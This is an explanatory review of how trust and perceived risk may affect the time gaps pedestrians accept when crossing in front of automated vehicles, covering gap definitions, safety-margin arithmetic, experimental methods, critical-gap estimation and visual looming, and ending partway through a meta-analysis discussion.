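# How trust and perceived risk shape the time gaps pedestrians accept in front of automated vehicles

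## What are accepted gaps, trust and perceived risk?

Gap acceptance is a pedestrian's decision about whether the time before the next vehicle arrives is long enough to cross the road. Pedestrians make this decision most often where nothing else determines who goes first, such as in the middle of a block or at a junction without signals. Traffic engineers study it because the gaps pedestrians accept affect how long they wait at the kerb and how close the next vehicle comes to them.

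Automated vehicles complicate the decision because the pedestrian has to predict what a machine will do. An automated vehicle does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions such as a particular district or dry weather, and no human has to be ready to intervene. One proposal links the pedestrian's prediction to two attitudes, trust and perceived risk. Trust is the belief that an automated vehicle will behave safely towards the pedestrian. Perceived risk is a person's own judgement of how likely and how serious a collision would be if they crossed. According to this proposal, people who trust the vehicle see less risk in crossing, and people who see less risk accept a shorter gap.

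### Gaps, headways and arrival times

When two cars pass a pedestrian at the kerb, one behind the other, the time gap runs from the moment the first car's rear bumper clears the crossing point to the moment the second car's front bumper reaches it. The headway runs from front bumper to front bumper, so it also includes the time the first car takes to pass. The University of Idaho's teaching page *Traffic Flow Parameters* defines both in seconds. The two are close for cars at town speeds, since a 4.5 m car at 50 km/h passes a point in about 0.3 s. A 9.5 m truck at 20 km/h takes 1.7 s, so a 5 s headway behind it leaves the pedestrian a gap of only 3.3 s.

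Official definitions of "gap" vary. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022) treats headway as a time but gap as the distance between the two vehicles. Research on crossing mostly uses times, which account for vehicle speed. A 56 m gap lasts 4 s when traffic moves at 50 km/h and 6.7 s at 30 km/h.

Time to arrival is an approaching vehicle's distance from the pedestrian's path divided by its speed, which is how long it will take to get there if its speed doesn't change. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) calls this the gap, and Jayaraman (2021), in *Human Behavior Modeling and Human Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles*, defines a traffic gap in much the same way. The time gap and the time to arrival are equal only at the instant the first vehicle clears the crossing point. After that, the time gap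 stays the same, while the time to arrival decreases.

An accepted gap is one in which a pedestrian crosses, or says they would cross, but studies measure it differently. In *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020), a gap opens when a vehicle has just passed, and the pedestrian accepts it by starting to cross at any point before it closes. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) measures the accepted gap as the time remaining when the pedestrian enters the roadway. A pedestrian who waits 0.6 s before entering the roadway in a 4 s gap has therefore accepted 4 s by the first definition and 3.4 s by the second.

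Dividing distance by speed also assumes that the vehicle will not slow down. Drivers often do, and pedestrians know it. A person who steps into a 2.5 s gap may be reckless, or may have correctly guessed that the driver would brake.

An accepted gap can be longer than the shortest gap the person would take. A pedestrian who would accept 4 s will also accept 8 s. An accepted gap therefore shows only that the person's threshold is no longer than the gap they took, and a rejected gap suggests that it is longer than the one they let pass. This threshold is called the critical gap, which is the gap that a pedestrian, or a group on average, is as likely to accept as to reject. To estimate it for a group, researchers measure the share of people who accept gaps of different lengths and find the length at which that share reaches one half. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior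 at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) uses the term in this sense.

Highway engineers use nearly the same words for a different quantity, the time a pedestrian needs. The US National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) calculates what it calls the critical headway for one pedestrian as

critical headway = crossing length ÷ walking speed + allowance for starting and clearing

with a default walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 m) per second and a default allowance of 3 s. A single lane 3.5 m wide then comes out at about 6.3 s. Earlier crossing guidelines from the National Academies apply the same formula under the name "critical gap" and describe the result as the time below which a pedestrian will not start to cross. That description is a claim about behaviour, and nothing in the formula supports it. Half the people at a kerb could be accepting gaps of 4 s while the formula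 puts the requirement at 6.3 s. Only the statistical critical gap, the fifty-fifty point, can show whether people's choices have changed.

### One crossing, worked through

Suppose cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, along a single lane 3.5 m wide, with a time gap of 4 s between them. A pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s, which *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?* (Western, Withall and colleagues, 2025) gives as the speed typically used to time pedestrian signals. If the pedestrian steps out as soon as one car passes, the next is 4 × 13.9, or about 56 m, away. Crossing takes 3.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.9 s. When the pedestrian reaches the far edge of the lane, the car has covered 41 m and is 15 m, or 1.1 s, away.

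That 1.1 s is the safety margin, the time between the pedestrian leaving the vehicle's path and the vehicle reaching it. Many papers call it post-encroachment time. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026) treats it as a stand-in for collision risk, which is useful because actual collisions are too rare to count in an experiment. For a vehicle that keeps its speed, the arithmetic is

safety margin = time gap − starting delay − (lane width ÷ walking speed)

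so every tenth of a second that the pedestrian loses comes straight off the margin. Few people start at once. In *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, the average delay between the lead car passing and the pedestrian entering the gap was about 0.6 s for adults and 0.9 s for older adults. Walking speed varies at least as much. Western and colleagues cite averages for people over 65 in the UK of 0.9 m/s for men and 0.8 m/s for women. Putting those figures into the same 4 s gap gives the following.

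| Starting delay | Walking speed | Time until clear of the lane | Safety margin | Car's distance at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 m/s | 2.9 s | 1.1 s | 15 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.2 m/s | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| none | 0.9 m/s | 3.9 s | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| none | 0.8 m/s | 4.4 s | −0.4 s | already there |
| 0.9 s | 0.9 m/s | 4.8 s | −0.8 s | already there |

Every row has the same gap and the same car. An ordinary hesitation removes more than half the margin. A pedestrian who walks slower than about 0.88 m/s is still in the lane when the car arrives, even if they start without delay.

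A negative margin does not always lead to a collision, because the driver may brake or the pedestrian may start running. The calculation also slightly underestimates the margin, because a car is narrower than its lane. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane leaves 0.85 m free on the far side, so a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s clears the car's path about 0.7 s before leaving the lane. However, the calculation does not allow for a driver who speeds up or a pedestrian who stumbles.

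Margins recorded on real roads depend on the driver as well as the pedestrian. If the driver slows, the margin grows even though the pedestrian has done nothing differently. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* notes that its "minimum time gap", the time left as the pedestrian is about to leave the vehicle's path, combines the pedestrian's choice with the driver's response. The vehicle's time to arrival when the pedestrian stepped out comes closer to describing the pedestrian's own choice.

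### Trust and perceived risk

Much research on trust in machines draws on Lee and See's 2004 definition, which Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) quote in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*. It defines trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and the individual is vulnerable. The definition also fits a pedestrian at the kerb, who wants to cross the road, is uncertain what the vehicle will do, and could be hit by it.

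A pedestrian's trust in an automated vehicle has several parts. According to Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, a person in front of a fully automated vehicle needs to feel sure that it will detect them, work out that they mean to cross, stop, and stay stopped until they are safely over. Someone could easily be certain that the sensors will detect a person but much less certain that the software can tell a person about to cross from one waiting for a bus.

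Avetisyan and colleagues use a model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust into three layers: a general tendency to trust automation (dispositional trust), trust built through experience with a particular system (learned trust), and trust that depends on the current situation (situational trust). Someone who has never met an automated vehicle has little to rely on except general disposition and hearsay, while someone who walks past dozens every day has learned from experience, though perhaps only how the vehicles behave in light traffic and good weather.

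Overtrust and undertrust are trust above or below the level a vehicle's performance justifies. A pedestrian who overtrusts a vehicle may expect it to brake when it won't, while undertrust usually only delays the pedestrian. Whether more trust is better therefore depends on how well the vehicle performs.

Perceived risk is also an attitude, and it can also be mistaken. Avetisyan and colleagues distinguish it from actual risk, the objective probability of failure, and note that personal bias, past experience and media coverage all shape it. In Jayaraman's example of how the two can differ, a vehicle drives as close to a pedestrian as it safely can and then brakes hard every time. It might never hit anyone, but pedestrians would still have good reason to feel unsafe. Perceived risk has two components, likelihood and severity, and one can change without the other. A heavy truck and a small car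 might seem equally likely to hit someone crossing in a 4 s gap, yet most people would expect the truck to do more harm.

Trust and perceived risk both concern safety, but trust is about the vehicle, while perceived risk is about crossing in front of it at a particular moment. A person who fully trusts an automated car can still think it extremely dangerous to step out half a second before it arrives, because no braking system could stop it in time. Likewise, someone who distrusts the technology may see no danger in crossing when the nearest car is 15 s away. If trust does affect perceived risk, it should do so mainly at gaps between these extremes, where the outcome depends on what the vehicle does next.

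Willingness to cross is a readiness to act, distinct from both trust and perceived risk. Someone late for a train may judge a crossing risky and go anyway, while someone who sees almost no risk may wait out of habit or because a child is watching. Jayaraman similarly distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour, and notes that workload, awareness of the situation and the system's capability also influence what people do. Some definitions blur this distinction. Motamedi and colleagues, for instance, define trust partly as how comfortable a pedestrian would feel about crossing in front of the vehicle, or about a loved one doing so. That definition to some degree builds in a link between trust and the intention to cross before any data are collected.

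### Without a driver

Pedestrians take information from both vehicles and their drivers. Motamedi and colleagues call a vehicle's speed, its distance and the size of the gap implicit cues, and a driver's eye contact or hand wave explicit cues. According to them, pedestrians look first to the implicit cues and then, especially when those are ambiguous, to the driver for confirmation. Without a driver, pedestrians lose that confirmation, and Jayaraman expects them to rely more heavily on the vehicle's movement and to be less sure of what it will do. Some designers want to replace the driver's cues with external displays, which are lights, symbols or text on the outside of the vehicle that show pedestrians what it is doing or will do.

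How much pedestrians lose without a driver's signals probably depends on the encounter. When a car has slowed to walking pace and it is unclear who should go first, a nod from the driver can resolve it. At 56 m and 50 km/h, as in the worked crossing, few people could make out a driver's eyes. In both cases, a pedestrian facing an automated vehicle has to rely on some general belief about how such vehicles behave, so trust could affect the gap they accept. A person who doubts that the vehicle has seen them may wait for a longer gap, while one who assumes that automated vehicles always yield may take a shorter one.

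### The proposed chain

In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) surveyed 603 people who watched a virtual platoon of automated trucks, meaning several trucks driving in a close, linked convoy. They hypothesise that people who trust the trucks more see less risk in crossing, and that people who see less risk accept shorter gaps. Greater trust should therefore go with shorter accepted gaps, a pattern called mediation because trust affects the gap through perceived risk. They also hypothesise a direct link, through which trust would shorten the gap even among people who see the same amount of risk. In the worked crossing, a pedestrian whose greater trust led them to accept 3.5 s instead of 4 s would shorten the gap by only an eighth but the safety margin by almost half, from 1.1 s to 0.6 s.

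## How do researchers measure the accepted gap, trust and perceived risk?

The design of a crossing study can shift the accepted gap by half a second or more, as much as the change in trust did in the worked crossing example, so it helps to know what participants did in each study before comparing results. Some walked across a real road, while others only pressed a key at home.

### What participants do

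In roadside video studies, researchers film pedestrians going about their own errands, often without their noticing, then time each gap and note who took it. A review by Ye and colleagues lists one study of 11,500 pedestrians at thirteen crossings in Shanghai (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and another of 46,170 accepted and rejected gaps in Mumbai (Kadali and Vedagiri, 2020). The pedestrians face real danger and real time pressure, but researchers can't choose which gaps they meet, and video can't show whether someone who waited was afraid of the traffic or reading a message. Some teams therefore question people on the spot, as Soathong and colleagues (2021) did with 400 people at four roadsides in Auckland.

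Terwilliger, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, used video filmed from inside cars over about 200,000 miles of driving around Boston. Software picked out clips of probable crossings, and people then marked the moment the pedestrian entered the car's path. In 34% of 284 crossings, the driver slowed so much that the car's time to arrival grew before the pedestrian stepped in front, so those pedestrians accepted a gap that the driver was making for them. The clips also can't be used to calculate a critical gap, because they show only people who crossed and that calculation needs the gaps people refused.

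Few researchers have a driverless car to experiment with, so some simulate one in what is called a Wizard of Oz study. A human drives while hidden, for example inside a costume that looks like a car seat, so that the car seems empty from the kerb. Participants stand at the roadside and signal their decision with a step or a button. They usually don't cross, because safety requirements keep them from walking in front of an oncoming vehicle, as *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) notes. The method shows how people react to a real car with no visible driver, but not how they react to the way software drives, since a person is still steering and braking. Participants may also trust the experimenters to keep them safe, whatever they think of automation. Samples tend to be small. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, for example, tested 24 people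 in Delft in 2018.

Online video surveys reach far more people. Participants watch a film or animation, then press a key or answer a question to show whether they would cross. Feng and colleagues (2024) surveyed 589 people in China this way. A sample this large can reveal weak links between attitudes and choices that a sample of 24 would probably miss. However, participants face no danger and don't have to walk. When Liu and Tung (2014) had 32 people watch traffic films and press the space bar, older participants made the same choices as younger ones, although their slower walking would have left them smaller safety margins. Older people may misjudge their own speed, or pressing a key may give them no reason to think about it.

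Terwilliger and colleagues used an online task to measure how well people judge a car's arrival time, separately from how much risk they are willing to take. The 66 participants watched a car drive towards a white line and vanish before reaching it, then pressed the space bar when they thought it would have arrived.

In virtual reality, the participant wears a headset whose picture changes as they turn their head. Depending on the laboratory, they press a button, take one step or walk across a virtual lane. Researchers can set the gap to within a tenth of a second, replace the driver with an empty seat and repeat the scene exactly. Collisions can't hurt participants, which makes the method safe but may also change how they behave. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* reports a significantly lower critical gap, and less stress, when participants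 did not physically cross. Studies that use a button or a single step may therefore understate the gap people need when they have to walk.

Walk-in simulators project the road onto large screens around the participant, who can see their own body and walk a few metres. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) used a corridor of screens 7 m long with no image on the floor, so cars disappeared while directly in front of the participant. Ye and colleagues point out that such rooms are expensive and take up a lot of space. In *Cognitive—Motor Interference in an Ecologically Valid Street Crossing Scenario*, Janouch, Drescher and colleagues (2018) used a treadmill facing three television screens, so that walking moved the participant through a virtual street. Participants kept one hand on the rail and were told not to run, so they could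 not speed up, as pedestrians usually would, when a gap turned out to be too short.

Where robotaxis already carry passengers, researchers can film people crossing in front of cars that drive themselves. As in any roadside study, the pedestrians are crossing a real road, and a mistake could injure them. Their reasons for crossing are hard to infer from the footage. If people accept shorter gaps in front of robotaxis, they may trust the software, or they may have seen the car start to brake. Some may not have noticed that the driver's seat was empty. To learn about trust, researchers have to stop people and ask, and people who have just crossed safely may trust the car more than they did before crossing.

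A controlled trial with a real automated vehicle avoids some of this. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, had 18 people try to cross in front of one at a crosswalk, and again in a virtual copy of the same place. The team varied the vehicle's driving style and used an external display. In the paper, "behavioural gap" means the difference between what people do in the two settings, not a time gap.

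### From choices to a critical gap

Researchers who know which gaps people took and which they refused can estimate the critical gap by logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no choices:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × g))

P is the chance that a pedestrian accepts a gap of g seconds, and e is about 2.718. The number b sets how steeply acceptance climbs with each extra second, and a moves the curve left or right. P is one half when a + b × g equals zero, so

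critical gap = −a ÷ b

Suppose that 100 people each judge five gaps. All the numbers here are invented.

| Gap | People who accept, out of 100 (invented) | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5 | 4.7% |
| 3 s | 18 | 18.2% |
| 4 s | 50 | 50.0% |
| 5 s | 82 | 81.8% |
| 6 s | 95 | 95.3% |

The best fit has a ≈ −6 and b ≈ 1.5, which puts the critical gap at 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 s. The average accepted gap in the same data is 5.0 s, because most people who accept 4 s also accept 5 s and 6 s. If the researchers add a 10 s gap and all 100 people accept it, the average accepted gap rises to 6.4 s while the critical gap stays at 4 s. The average accepted gap therefore depends on the gaps the traffic offers as well as on the people. On real roads in Izmir, Turkey, Alver and Onelcin (2018) found an average accepted gap of 7.22 s but a critical gap of 3 to 3.3 s in one lane, according to Ye and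 colleagues' review.

The same formula can include trust. Suppose researchers rate trust from 1 to 5 and add the term 0.3 × (trust − 3), where 0.3 is another invented figure. The critical gap stays at 4 s for a person who scores 3 and falls to (6 − 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 3.6 s for a person who scores 5. Because the result is in seconds, researchers can use it directly in the safety margin calculation.

A cautious pedestrian may refuse ten gaps before accepting one, while a bold pedestrian accepts the first. If researchers pool every gap, the cautious pedestrian counts eleven times and the bold one once, so the estimate for the group is too long. Schneider and colleagues accounted for repeated choices by giving each participant a separate value of a. The estimate also depends on the method. Pawar and Patil (2016), whose study Ye and colleagues also summarise, applied several methods to 1,107 gaps at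 two crossings in India and found critical gaps from 3.6 s to 4.3 s. Simpler deterministic methods gave shorter critical gaps than probabilistic methods.

### Gaps in rising and random order

In Janouch and colleagues' simulator, the gaps in the near lane grew from 2 s to 6 s in steps of half a second, and the sequence repeated if the participant had not crossed. Someone who took the 3 s gap had let two gaps totalling 4.5 s go by, while someone who took the 5 s gap had let six go by, totalling 19.5 s, not counting the time the cars took to pass. Gap size, waiting time and the number of gaps seen all rise together within one run of the sequence, so a researcher can't tell which of them led the person to step out.

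Waiting probably affects which gaps pedestrians accept. In Ye and colleagues' review, Kadali and colleagues (2015) found that pedestrians in Mumbai accepted shorter gaps the longer they had waited, which looks like impatience. Pawar and Yadav (2022), however, found that pedestrians who had waited longer were less likely to accept a gap. This may be partly because the people still at the kerb after half a minute are those who refuse most gaps. Because the direction of the effect is uncertain, researchers can't simply subtract it from the results of a rising sequence of gaps.

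Participants may also notice the pattern after three or four gaps, each longer than the last, and wait for the next one. The accepted gap then overstates what they would have taken on an ordinary street. Slowness also inflates the accepted gap. Janouch and colleagues found that people who had to type numbers while crossing took longer to start and missed more opportunities, especially if they were older. In a rising sequence, anyone who misses an opportunity gets a longer gap next, even if their view of the risk hasn't changed. This problem also affects Ye and colleagues' truck platoon, in which the headways grew from 2 s to 9 s.

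The advantage of a rising sequence is that a single crossing narrows down a person's threshold. Someone who refuses 4.5 s and accepts 5 s has a threshold between the two, at least at that moment. Psychologists who study perception call this technique the method of limits, and they usually run the series downwards as well so that the biases of the two orders can cancel.

Showing gaps in random order keeps gap size from being tied to how long a participant has waited. *Rethinking infrastructure design* (2022) describes a headset study in which the researchers shuffled the gaps before each scene, so a long gap could come first or last. But a participant who takes the first long gap never shows what they would have done with a shorter one. Schneider and colleagues showed only one gap per trial, between two cars. Every participant judged gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s at two speeds, twice each, in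 random order. Each person therefore gave an answer for every gap, but nobody waited through a stream of traffic, so the experiment can't show the effect of impatience.

### Simulation and the street

Schneider and colleagues ran their task with real cars on a test track, in a walk-in simulator, and in a headset, using a separate group of 30 people aged 20 to 35 for each. Participants stepped forward if they would cross but did not walk over, even on the track. Averaged over both speeds, they accepted 85% of the 4 s gaps on the track and about 63% in the headset. Linear interpolation between the acceptance rates at 3 s and 4 s suggests that participants would accept half of the gaps at about 3.1 s on the track, 3.2 s in the walk-in simulator and 3.7 s in the headset, which is about 0.6 s longer than on the track.

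Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, also tested 30 people but found a difference in the opposite direction. The table shows these results alongside those of Angulo, Robartes and colleagues (2023), who compared a real crossing with a virtual replica in *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool*.

| Study | Measure | Real road or track | Headset |
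|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | share of gaps accepted, by stepping forward | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | shortest acceptable time to arrival, by stepping back | 2.8 s | about 2 s |
| Angulo and colleagues | median accepted gap | 8.05 s | 8.20 s |
| Angulo and colleagues, as Ye and colleagues summarise them | critical gap | 5.12 s | 7 s |

Schneider and colleagues suggest that the top two rows may conflict because people in virtual reality are slow to commit to any decision. They would then look cautious when they have to step forward to accept a gap, because hesitation counts as a refusal, and bold when they have to step back to refuse one, because hesitation counts as acceptance. This explanation fits both results, but it remains a conjecture because no participant in either study performed both tasks. Bhagavathula and colleagues (2018) compared matched real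 and virtual scenes and found less intention to cross in the virtual one, which agrees with Schneider and colleagues' result.

The last two rows seem to contradict each other. Ye and colleagues' summary gives critical gaps of 5.12 s on the street and 7 s in the headset, and describes the headset users as more conservative. The study's own abstract reports similar gap acceptance in the two settings, with no significant difference in the medians. Both could be true. The abstract also reports that acceptance changed with gap size at a similar rate in both settings. That rate corresponds to b in the formula, and two curves with the same b have different critical gaps if a differs. But the two critical gaps come from a one-line summary by other researchers, while Angulo and colleagues conclude that the simulation reproduced natural crossing, so it would be unwise to subtract 2 s from headset results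 based on those figures.

People can accept about the same share of gaps in a simulator as on a test track, yet cross more dangerously. In Schneider and colleagues' walk-in simulator, people accepted 45.0% of gaps, compared with 47.5% on the track. But assuming their usual walking speed, 11.5% of the simulator crossings would have ended with the pedestrian still in the car's way, compared with 3.8% on the track. People on the track mostly started to move before the first car had completely passed, while people in the study's two simulators started later. Vehicle speed also had a clearer effect in both simulators than on the track, perhaps because people find it harder to judge speed on a screen.

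Perceived risk was also higher in both simulators, where participants rated their decisions as less safe and a collision as more likely than people on the track did, even though the simulated cars couldn't hurt them. Some of these differences may come from the participants, since the groups contained different people and the track was in Germany while the simulators were in France. Even so, comparing two kinds of vehicle in the same headset is more reliable than comparing a headset study with a street study.

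### Questionnaires and ratings

Trust and perceived risk have to come from what people report. So do the everyday habits that might explain why one person takes shorter gaps than another whatever the vehicle. The Pedestrian Behavior Questionnaire, which Deb and colleagues developed in 2017, covers those habits. Its short form has 20 statements, four for each of five kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Sample statement, as Ye and colleagues used it |
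|---|---|
| Violations | "I cross the street even though the pedestrian light is red." |
| Errors | "I run across the street without looking because I am in a hurry." |
| Lapses | "I cross without looking because I am talking with someone." |
| Aggressive behaviours | "I cross very slowly to annoy a driver." |
| Positive behaviours | "I thank the driver who stopped to let me cross." |

Researchers have tested the short form in countries including the US, China and Kenya. It relies on self-reports, and people may not fully admit to bad habits. One "error" statement describes crossing in front of oncoming vehicles in the belief that they will stop. That belief is close to trust in drivers, so the wording may partly explain a link between errors and trust, or between errors and low perceived risk.

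Deb and colleagues also wrote the pedestrian receptivity scale, which measures how ready people are to share the road with fully automated vehicles (FAVs). Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, quote statements from the scale such as "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs". Other statements concern what people important to the respondent would think. Deb and colleagues aimed to measure five factors, including trust and social norms, but their data supported only three: safety, interaction and compatibility with existing traffic. Nordhoff and colleagues report that one later French study recovered the original five, while another found three different ones. A total score may still separate enthusiasts from sceptics, but researchers can't be sure that "trust" on this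 scale means the same thing in each sample.

Questionnaires also differ in which statements they use to measure trust and which to measure safety. Nordhoff and colleagues use a statement about feeling safer when crossing in front of automated vehicles to measure safety, while Ye and colleagues use almost the same statement, about an automated truck, to measure trust. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' trust statements, "I would intentionally step onto the road in front of an automated vehicle", describes an intention to act. Trust scores based on such statements have the same flaw as Motamedi and colleagues' definition, because they partly measure perceived risk and willingness to cross.

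Many older trust scales have a different weakness. They were written for people who operate a machine, but a pedestrian doesn't operate the car and can't switch it off. *Examining pedestrians’ trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* reports interviews with 36 people in China who had just encountered automated cars in virtual reality. The researchers wanted to know what trust consists of for someone outside the vehicle, including moral expectations such as that the car will obey traffic rules. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians’ initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) presents a scale, based on a survey of 436 pedestrians, for the trust people have before they have dealt with such a vehicle. Its seven areas include a general tendency to trust, the vehicle's perceived reliability and predictability, familiarity, and three moral areas (respect for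 authority, care for others and sanctity). The scale suits the many people who have never encountered a driverless car, and asking the same people again later could show how their trust changes. However, a person's general trust in automated vehicles is a poor guide to how they judge one car at one moment.

Researchers can measure the perceived risk of each gap by asking for a single rating after each trial, for example "How risky would it have been to cross just now?" on a scale from 1 to 10. A participant can then answer 9 after a 2 s gap and 2 after an 8 s gap, whereas a questionnaire at the end of the session would mix the two. A single question is quick to answer, but one number can't separate the likelihood of a collision from its severity. Repeated questions about danger may also make people more careful as the session goes on. And because the rating comes after the choice, someone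 who has just stepped out may call the gap safe to justify taking it.

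## How much of the decision depends on the vehicle's speed, size and distance?

Two people who trust automated vehicles equally may still accept different time gaps if one faces a car travelling at 30 km/h and the other a car travelling at 60 km/h. Researchers need to know how much the vehicle's speed, size and distance change the accepted gap on their own before they can attribute a shorter gap to trust. Speed alone can change the gap by about half a second.

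### The growing image

As a vehicle approaches, its image in the pedestrian's eye grows, slowly at first and then very quickly. Psychologists call this visual looming. They measure it as the rate at which the vehicle's visual angle widens, meaning the angle between the lines from the eye to the vehicle's two sides. For a vehicle coming straight at the observer, Tian (2023), in *Psychological Mechanisms in Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviour*, gives the formula

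looming = width × speed ÷ (distance² + width² ÷ 4)

The result is in radians per second, and a radian is about 57 degrees. A car 1.8 m wide travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) is 33.3 m away when it is 4 s away, so its looming is 1.8 × 8.33 ÷ (1,111 + 0.81), or about 0.0135. At 60 km/h, the same car is 66.7 m away when it is 4 s away, and its looming is about 0.0067. Its image grows half as fast at the higher speed, so it looks less urgent even though it will arrive just as soon. The table also includes a truck 2.8 m wide.

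| Vehicle, 4 s away | Speed | Distance | Looming (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 30 km/h | 33 m | 0.0135 |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 60 km/h | 67 m | 0.0067 |
| Truck, 2.8 m wide | 30 km/h | 33 m | 0.0210 |
| Truck, 2.8 m wide | 60 km/h | 67 m | 0.0105 |

The width² ÷ 4 term barely matters at these distances. Without it, looming is width ÷ (speed × time²), where time is the time to arrival. A truck doing about 47 km/h therefore looms as fast as a car doing 30 km/h if both are 4 s away. If the distance is fixed instead of the time, higher speed makes a vehicle loom faster rather than slower. A car 40 m away looms twice as fast at 60 km/h as at 30 km/h.

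A pedestrian who reacted only to looming would accept a 2.8 s gap in front of the 60 km/h car as readily as a 4 s gap in front of the 30 km/h car. The shorter gap would use up the whole 1.1 s safety margin from the worked crossing example.

The eye receives enough information to avoid this mistake. Dividing the visual angle by the looming gives a quantity called tau, which is close to the true time to arrival whatever the vehicle's size or speed. For the car at 30 km/h, tau is 0.054 ÷ 0.0135, or 4 s, and it is the same for the car at 60 km/h. Tian draws on a framework by the psychologist Patricia DeLucia, in which people judge distant objects by simple cues such as size and looming, and use tau only for close ones.

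Tau can also show whether a car is braking hard enough to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. At a constant speed, tau falls by one second every second. If it falls by half a second or less every second, the car is braking hard enough. In one of Tian's scenarios, a car doing 25 mph (40 km/h) starts to brake 38.5 m away. Tau at first falls by 0.47 s per second, and the car stops 2.5 m short. However, Tian found that people watching a car early in its approach tended to take a low speed as a sign that it was giving way, whether or not it was slowing down.

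### Faster cars, shorter gaps

In *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) analysed crossings by 60 people aged 19 to 34 in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Two cars drove past at the same steady speed, and participants walked across a 3.5 m lane between them if they felt safe. Each participant faced every combination of four gaps and three speeds six times. Tian's thesis gives the share of gaps that people accepted.

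| Gap | 40 km/h (25 mph) | 48 km/h (30 mph) | 56 km/h (35 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

The critical gap, estimated by linear interpolation, was about 4.2 s for cars doing 40 km/h and 3.7 s for cars doing 56 km/h. Participants walked faster in shorter gaps, but they did not walk faster in front of faster cars to compensate for accepting shorter gaps. For every 100 gaps of 3 s that people met, the car arrived before a crossing pedestrian had reached the far kerb about 19 times at 40 km/h and about 25 times at 56 km/h.

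The Leeds data don't fit the suggestion, made by some earlier researchers, that pedestrians judge distance in metres and ignore time. When a car was 3 s away at 56 km/h, or 47 m off, 28% of people crossed in front of it. When a car was 4 s away at 40 km/h, 45% crossed, even though it was slightly closer, at 45 m. Looming matches this difference, because fewer people crossed in front of the car that loomed faster. By the formula above, the faster car looms at 0.0138 radians per second and the slower one at 0.0109.

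Tian and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve with the logarithm of looming as its only input. They calculated looming with a fuller formula that includes the side of the car, which a person at the kerb can partly see. This curve fitted the choices better than one that used speed and time gap separately, despite having one fewer parameter. Across the twelve combinations of gap and speed, looming accounted for about 98% of the variation in acceptance (measured on the logistic scale). It did equally well with Lobjois and Cavallo's 2007 data. But half the people crossed when looming was about 0.011 radians per second in Leeds and 0.015 in the older data, so researchers can't apply one study's threshold to another.

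Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, explains the effect of speed differently, arguing that pedestrians try to judge time but do so badly. Petzoldt showed students clips of a car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the car was 1 to 5 s away, and the students pressed a key to say whether they would cross. Their critical gap averaged 3.57 s at 30 km/h and 2.98 s at 50 km/h. In a separate task, the same students pressed the space bar when they thought the car would have arrived, and they waited longer for the faster car. When Petzoldt replaced the true gaps with each student's own estimates, the critical gaps became 3.80 s and 3.70 s.

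The remaining difference of 0.1 s is weaker support for misjudged time than it looks, because the estimates varied so much that the result is also compatible with a difference of up to about 0.6 s, as large as the original effect. In a second experiment, with 44 people and film of real cars, using the estimates reduced the effect of speed substantially but did not remove it. Tian and colleagues also point to an experiment in which speed affected arrival estimates and crossing decisions differently.

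Accepting shorter gaps in front of faster cars may be a rational response to noisy vision rather than an error. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), a simulated pedestrian with noisy vision learned the best crossing strategy it could, and it also accepted shorter gaps when cars were faster. "Rational" here depends on how the researchers weighed a collision against a delay, and a real pedestrian may weigh them differently.

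None of the three explanations involves an opinion about who or what is driving. But looming predicts the average choice in a given situation much better than it predicts who will cross, which leaves plenty that opinions could explain. Among Petzoldt's students, the standard deviation at the same speed was 0.8 to 0.9 s, more than the 0.6 s difference between the two speeds. If trust matters, it should account for part of that variation.

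### When speed appears to work the other way

*To cross or not to cross?* (Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of studies of mid-block crossings, seems to contradict the laboratory results. It found that each extra unit of vehicle speed cut the odds of crossing by 10%, while each extra unit of time gap multiplied them by 7.2. If the unit is a second, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a 4 s gap would have an 88% chance of accepting a 5 s gap.

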